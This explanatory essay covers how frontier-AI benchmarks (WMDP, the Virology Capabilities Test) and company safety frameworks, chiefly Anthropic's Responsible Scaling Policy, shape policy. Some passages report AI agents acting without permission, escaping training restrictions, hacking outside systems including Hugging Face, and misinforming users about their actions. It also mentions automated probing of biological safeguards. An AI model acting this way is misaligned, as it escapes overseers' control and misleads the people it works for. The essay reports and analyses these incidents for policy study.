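# How benchmarks and safety frameworks for frontier AI shape policy

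## What these tests and frameworks are, and how to tell whether they changed policy

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies, research groups and governments test these models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers also publish documents committing them to take precautions if a test reveals such an ability. Governments have begun to use both in making policy. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found no other jurisdiction with this requirement at the time. It is much less clear how often a test or a company document has changed a decision.

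### From a test question to a safeguard

An evaluation, in the broad sense, is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, called test items, and a scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. People in the field do not use these words consistently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, warns in a footnote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that others use "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

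A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have equivalents. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, prototyped the idea behind these frameworks. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework or rule calls for stronger safeguards.

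In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Virologists write 200 questions, each about an experiment that went wrong. One describes a dish of cells that died two days early and asks which of five steps in the procedure was to blame. The model answers 124 questions correctly, a score of 62%, while practising virologists average 40%. In its safety framework, the developer has defined a threshold, "the model gives novices substantial help in producing a dangerous virus", and has promised to look more closely at any model that scores above 60%. It therefore runs a trial in which 100 students attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work, half with the model and half with only an internet search. Of the 50 students with the model, 24 succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 without it. This difference is the model's uplift.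 The developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Its framework then requires a filter that blocks answers about dangerous viruses, and tighter security around the files that a thief would need to copy the model.

Any of those steps can fail. On 200 questions, a measured 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 69%. That range includes the 60% threshold, so another 200 questions of the same difficulty might have put the model below it. The score also depends on prompting, which is part of elicitation, the work of drawing out of a model the level of performance evaluators want to measure. With careless elicitation, the same model might score 50%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns evaluators that a model may have seen the questions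 in training, may find the answers online, or may behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested.

Inferring danger from a test score is a harder problem to fix. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. Paskov and colleagues describe a failure of external validity: Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users who cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The same answer also helps some users more than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. A state programme may already have centrifuges, but a novice does not.

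Benchmarks also wear out. If next year's models all score between 96% and 98% on the virology questions, the test has reached saturation: it no longer tells them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a formula. The power of one item to separate models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z is the degree to which developers or their models have already seen the item or trained towards it. The function φ peaks where θ equals c and falls away on both sides, so an item is useful only while it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As c rises the easy questions go dead first, and replacements cost more because fewer people are able to write them. For policy the consequence is rather mechanical. If a legislature wrote "above 60% on the virology test" into a statute, the clause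 would before long catch every new model, dangerous or not.

The last link, from threshold to safeguard, depends on the developer keeping its word unless a law makes the framework binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from companies, testing organisations, universities and civil society in early 2024, when nearly all such testing was voluntary. It reports that test results did not always change what a company did or released.

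### Who makes the tests and who pays

Developers test their own models at their own expense and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The organisations around them are funded by gifts, contracts and public money, in very different proportions.

METR runs on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it large amounts of free model access. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has closer ties to the industry. Its directors' *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a multi-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, government contracts in the United States and the EU, and licence fees from several developers that use its tests.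 The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, also supported the creation of SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. A separate arm of SecureBio, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater, has $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio says that this arm has its own leadership and budget, and that the grant places no limits on what the model evaluators may publish.

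Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, takes money from both philanthropists and AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, as well as work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the European AI Office. Epoch AI does not lobby or make policy recommendations. RAND, a think tank of about 2,000 people, keeps its AI evaluation team financially independent of the industry and relies on philanthropists to fund it. The sponsors of RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* included Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who has also given to Epoch AI. Groups like these may be independent of AI companies and still share funders who care about the same dangers, so when several of them agree, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than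 several independent opinions would be.

Esposito and Zhang offer an economic reason for governments to pay for testing. Whoever builds a good benchmark captures only part of its value to society, so private producers will spend too little on keeping it valid. The two public bodies that come up most often are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science ministry (DSIT). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. DSIT budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and plans £60 million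 a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

### How a result reaches an official

Some evaluators design their tests with officials in mind from the start. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk to a Washington audience, Wei (2025) said that RAND's team begins by asking whether proof of a given ability would lead policymakers to act. The team may therefore choose an ability that is not the most worrying in isolation, because it connects to something officials already care about and to a policy tool they already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

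The team then chooses a method. From least to most realistic and expensive, the options are multiple-choice benchmarks, open-ended questions, long tasks in which the model must work through many steps towards a goal, and human uplift studies like the student trial in the invented example. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found methodological difficulties throughout the process, even as the results increasingly inform decisions.

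Wei said that an official may have only a minute for a one-page summary and won't know what a bare number means. The team therefore presents each result with a concrete account of how harm would happen, a risk threshold, and something the official could do. The threshold also helps because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and without a fixed line nobody reacts to the total increase in danger.

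A single group can use many routes to reach policymakers, as SecureBio did in 2025. According to Mueller and Donoughe, it published a research paper on its virology test, and five developers cited its evaluations in their system cards or risk frameworks. *Time* covered the test, and speakers referred to it throughout a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Staff also gave a national security briefing, presented to an advisory committee on export controls, and briefed CAISI. SecureBio has since added a public dashboard that charts more than three years of scores.

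Consultations are a slower and better-documented route. In January 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance about benchmarks through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers responded in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their own findings on the reliability of AI agents. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments of this sort on 40 US federal consultations about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Of the citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, so a new test can reach a regulator well before other scientists have checked it. Businesses cited less,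 but the paper notes that they have a large advantage in the press, in lobbying and in congressional testimony.

Results also reach policymakers through routes that leave little written record. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and outsiders cannot know which results come up in her conversations. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That left private briefings as the main way to share those results.

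### What counts as evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence can link a test or framework to a decision. Some are more likely than others to appear even if it made no difference.

Shared wording is the strongest evidence that a framework influenced a rule. If a legislature passes a rule for any model that "doubles a novice's rate of success over internet search alone", and that phrase appeared earlier in a developer's framework, the drafters almost certainly took it from there or from someone who had. A shared structure, with the same tests in the same order leading to the same safeguards, is also evidence of copying. But copying is evidence about the content of a rule, and the legislature might have passed some rule that year anyway and borrowed the nearest available text.

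The next kind of evidence is a reason stated by the decision-maker. For example, a minister who delays a model's release might cite the 62% score. People tend to give the reasons that sound best in public, so minutes from before the decision are better evidence than a press release after it. Companies' statements are harder to rely on, because a developer that says a test made it add safeguards has often written the test, the threshold and the announcement itself.

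Timing is weaker evidence that a test result influenced a policy decision. It counts only when documents link the two, such as an agenda or an email with the result attached, because new models and scores appear so often that some alarming result precedes almost any decision on AI.

Citation is the weakest evidence of influence on policy. Tran and colleagues report a study by a researcher named Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the comment changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies often cite comments in order to reject them, because a record showing that they considered everything helps them in court.

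These standards will miss some real influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the most workable way for policymakers to use evaluations is exploration, where officials gather evidence about which risks deserve attention. A test that leads a ministry to give biological risks higher priority may matter a great deal without ever appearing in the text of a rule.

Even when there is good evidence that a test or framework changed policy, an incident may also explain the change. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was disclosed to have slipped out of control and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte told a House hearing that week that the disclosure showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. But the push for a larger CAISI had begun before the disclosure. FedScoop also reported that his committee had approved the bill unanimously the month before, and that he had already proposed, then withdrawn,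 an amendment for $100 million a year. An incident can also work together with a test, by prompting officials to look for a measure that already exists.

Lobbying is harder to rule out, because the companies that write frameworks also employ lobbyists. If a law resembles a company's framework, the framework may have persuaded the drafters on its merits, or the company may have pressed for a rule it already met. The wording would be the same either way. Tran and colleagues repeat a caution from earlier work on regulation that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. The match also does not prove that the group's evidence persuaded the drafters. It helps to know who asked for the provision and whether the companies that supported it had opposed stricter versions.

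The remaining possibility is that officials had already made up their minds. This is especially hard to rule out with RAND's method, because if evaluators choose what to test by asking what policymakers already care about, results and policies will match even where no result changed anyone's mind. Earlier drafts of the policy are the best check. If officials drafted a provision before the evaluators had their result, the provision cannot have come from that result, though the result may have helped it survive.

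## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the commitments that followed it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other developers then published their own, and several governments now require one. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. In the February 2026 revision, it dropped the policy's best-known promise.

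### An if-then rule with a promise attached

The idea behind the policy took shape at METR earlier in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who developed and pitched it with METR, explains that if a company declares it isn't safe to train a model with ability X until precautions Y are in place, its staff have a strong reason to get Y ready in time. Anthropic calls this an internal forcing function.

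Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used in US laboratories. Under those levels, work with baker's yeast requires little more than a sink and a closed door, while work with Ebola requires sealed suits and airlocks. ASLs similarly tied precautions to a model's abilities. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no serious danger, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, would need ASL-3, which required tighter security against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

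The rule had force because Anthropic said it would stop training more capable models, or hold back their release, until the precautions were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with this promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some people in the AI safety community doubted that Anthropic would pause while its rivals carried on, and argued that the text did not strictly oblige it to.

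After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Those tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to become dangerous. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin is the most telling, because Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, which means it had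 promised a margin it did not yet know how to provide.

### Looser rules and new thresholds, 2024 to 2025

Version 2.0, in October 2024, relaxed several of these rules. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and committed instead to making a case each time that the model was still far enough below it. A model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would now trigger only further testing, not automatically stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and introduced internal reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

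In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards on a public one. The argument is reasonable, but no regulator had a say in the change, and Anthropic made it in the same month that it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into use.

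### What version 3 dropped

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy has no such trigger. For each threshold, it lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and a more demanding set that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic does not commit to following the second set unilaterally.

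Anthropic says three things went wrong with the old policy. The first was that it had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic still added safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to do the same.

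Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but in its view the US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, the precautions for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. According to the report, meeting RAND's top security standard, which is meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

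An argument about competition underlies these complaints. If one careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world could end up more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

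The argument has merit, but every developer can make it. If each company holds back only when the others do, nobody holds back first, and the 2023 promise was meant to have one company go first. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead unprotected, had not yet arisen. The timing does not help its case either. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automating AI research. It openly described the rewrite as a way to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Anthropic therefore changed the rule when it was close to restricting the company. A company would also discover that a rule was unworkable at that point, so the dates alone are not enough to tell whether Anthropic was avoiding the restriction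 or had found it unworkable.

The most balanced outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow. It values the new reports that version 3 requires, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already moved in this direction. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

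### The policy in force

Four small revisions followed between April and July 2026, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The last covers automated research, especially research on AI itself.

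Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the research threshold. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A company also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a developer would need a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling the output of researchers would not be enough, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In July 2026, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count either, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

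The promise to pause now appears only in an appendix, and it depends on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are containing the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and admits it will often lack the information to tell. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

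In place of the old trigger, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover its deployed models and the most dangerous ones it uses internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests mainly on rivals being just as dangerous, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, through eight numbered claims, including that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small and that Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. This format gives critics more to challenge than a test score does, but it also relies more on the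 writers' judgement.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it publicly grades itself. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own biological safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The target was for the system to match or beat what the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, could find together.

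The new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the research threshold. It based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any current model had met it. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR, which had seen the unredacted August report, thought the public version understated the acceleration.

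Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to substantial work. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research and submit its Risk Reports to at least one disinterested outside reviewer. It does not have to stop any work, whereas under version 2.2 a comparable finding would have required it to halt training and deployment unless the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

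### How other companies followed

Anthropic wanted the policy to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes his theory of a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, becomes known for it, and recruits more easily as a result. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know that the practice was the reason. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party, and he names no case that an outsider could check.

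There is good evidence that the idea spread, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was the cause. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both set thresholds that call for safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment.

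Some of the wording is also similar, as the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. Anthropic's version 2 threshold for biological weapons covers help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers help for novices with "a basic relevant technical background". Microsoft, like Anthropic, gives a STEM education as an example of such a background. But METR was promoting the idea in 2023, so companies could have taken the structure from METR rather than from Anthropic. The frameworks also use different baselines for measuring how much a model helps, which matters in practice. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

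Governments then extended this practice from a few companies to a wider group. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carried no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

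By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. METR also recorded which elements each policy contained.

| Element | Number of policies, out of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |
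| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

All twelve companies described safeguards and reserved the right to change their policies, but fewer said when they would halt development. METR found no commitment in xAI's policy to test models at full strength. This omission matters more because xAI relies on numerical benchmark scores more than most, and a company that tests less thoroughly can stay below a numerical limit without making its model any safer. METR's count credits Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on version 2.2 of its policy.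 Under version 3, which came after the count, those conditions depend on what competitors do.

Legislators have since written the frameworks into law, in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, is one of two nonprofits that have publicly graded the companies. For its AI Safety Index, it collects evidence on more than thirty indicators from published documents and a company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then assigns letter grades in six areas, including the frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall grade of C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company received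 better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than people.

SaferAI, a French group, focuses more narrowly on risk management. It scores companies against the practice of older hazardous industries, where a firm is expected to identify its risks, set a tolerable level for each and show that its controls keep the risk at that level. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, while xAI had 18%, and SaferAI called all of them weak. The two sets of grades rank the companies in at least roughly the same order. They are much less reliable as absolute measures, because each group has to decide what a perfect score requires, and both want stricter rules than the companies do.

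Neither set of grades has clearly changed what a company does. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade in October 2024, when version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced specific commitments with more general ones, and Anthropic continued in that direction. xAI had no framework in 2024 and published one in 2025, but it had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, and that deadline explains the timing at least as well as the low grades do.

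### Whether a framework has held back a model

A safety framework should matter most when a company wants to release a model but its own tests give it a reason not to. On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's tests had shown that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misinformed users about what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning that it gave up less easily on hard tasks, but a model trained to persist may also exceed limits it should respect. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quoted her as saying that the model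 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting honestly to users.

This is good evidence that test results changed a release, because the person responsible gave a specific reason and the decision was expensive. OpenAI dropped the model on the eve of its annual developer conference, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the cynical explanation, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, but finds it hard to reconcile with signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

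The evidence that OpenAI's framework changed the release is much thinner. In the reported statements, Jain did not mention the Preparedness Framework or any of its thresholds. The 2025 version of the framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Exceeding instructions and misleading the user are not among these categories, though they may be listed elsewhere. OpenAI announced on 3 September that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, but still released it. The framework permits this because a Critical rating calls for safeguards and does not forbid release. OpenAI withheld the next model for failing a standard that it had not published in the same form.

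Recent incidents are another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems several times that summer and autumn, including an Australian health statistics site. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be working offline during training got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and suspended training and some other uses of its most powerful models while it added precautions. A company in that position might well have held back a deceptive model even without a framework. OpenAI had already declined to release an early GPT model that it considered too dangerous in 2019, four years before the first framework.

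Jackson approves of the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold, announced the result and will decide when a later version passes. It plans to build its next versions on the same underlying model. Jackson proposes a regulator with the power to assess models before release, because a competitor under more financial pressure might release its model despite similar results.

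The effect of frameworks on safeguards is better documented. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions about biology, and it credits its policy with pushing it to develop them. No company is publicly known to have halted a model's training because the model crossed a threshold in a published framework.

### Whether company tests deserve the authority of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) take a more theoretical approach to Jackson's question about who sets the bar. They argue that AI companies gain authority over policy by talking about their own tests as if they were standards like those that govern medical devices or food safety. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts in the subject develop and a recognised body usually approves. People trust standards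 partly for the expertise behind them and partly because the procedure gives manufacturers, users and regulators a chance to object.

In most industries, the standard comes first and evaluators then check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the order is reversed. A company or research group releases a test, often without consulting anyone the technology affects, and the test is then treated as the standard, though nobody has agreed on one. Companies can then choose the tests that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs say this reversal makes political questions, such as whose safety counts and how much risk is acceptable, look like technical ones. It also lets experts in building AI pass as experts in child protection, elections or biosecurity, because they wrote the test.

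Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on a close reading of what companies and officials say. OpenAI, for example, describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Amodei compared AI with aircraft and cars, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation until the technical work is done. But in the passage they quote, Amodei argues that a testing and auditing regime needs good measurement to work, and he does not ask Congress to wait. Their account of how companies gain authority is plausible, but they do not trace any particular decision to the metaphor, as the usual tests of influence would require.

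The best reply to Abdu and Jacobs is that a standards committee needs an established way to measure what it standardises, and none exists for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's laboratory trial was out of date by the time it finished, and a committee seeking consensus among many parties would probably take longer. On this view, rough tests by interested parties are how a field finds out what a standard should contain. Abdu and Jacobs themselves mention that small groups of companies have written standards since the 1980s to avoid slow deliberation. Anthropic also does not claim the authority they describe. It has written that the science of evaluation cannot give conclusive answers, and that ideally third parties would judge whether a developer's safety case is adequate. In November 2026 Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of AI development.

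This reply works better against the charge that companies use tests to put off regulation than against the claim about who decides. California's law, for example, requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds.

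## Biology tests and the first safeguards they triggered

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which were stronger than those for any earlier Claude model. Its main worry was biological weapons. By then, researchers had spent about two years building tests of what models know about dangerous biology, and the tests had become steadily more practical.

### A public test of hazardous knowledge

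The first tests for biological risk were mostly private, so outside researchers could not check them or use them to make models safer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public alternative, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The consortium that developed the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, included the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, and SecureBio.

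Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing exactly what a weapon-maker needs to know would be dangerous, so the writers asked about related knowledge, such as research methods that someone would have to learn first. Two more specialists reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which is some evidence that the public set is a fair proxy for the more sensitive material.

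A model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model that scores high may still be unable to put its facts together into a working plan, and Li and colleagues did not claim that a high score meant danger. WMDP could therefore be used only to rule out danger, and it was already becoming less useful for that. When the benchmark was published, Yi-34B, a mid-sized model that anyone could download, answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

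WMDP has lasted longer in its other role, as a measure of unlearning, which means retraining a model to remove selected knowledge. Li and colleagues' method cut Yi-34B's biology score to 30.9%, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The method also removed a good deal of ordinary virology, which a vaccine researcher would want to keep. Unlearning researchers still use WMDP. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, uses a slightly smaller set, with about 1,270 biology questions.

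### Troubleshooting questions for virologists

Working with viruses takes more than knowing facts about them. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC to come closer to measuring practical skill. Chow reported the results in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, published by *TIME* in April 2025. The researchers consulted virologists to write questions that a web search would not answer. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. According to eWeek, the 322 questions cover fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is know-how people pick up by doing laboratory work and watching others do it.

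About three dozen leading virologists took the parts of the test that matched their specialities and averaged 22.1%. The format is much harsher than that of WMDP, where guessing alone would score higher than this. A test-taker must mark every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Five statements allow 31 possible answers, so blind guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 26.9%, and the October 2024 version 33.6%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, roughly the level of a team of top virologists.

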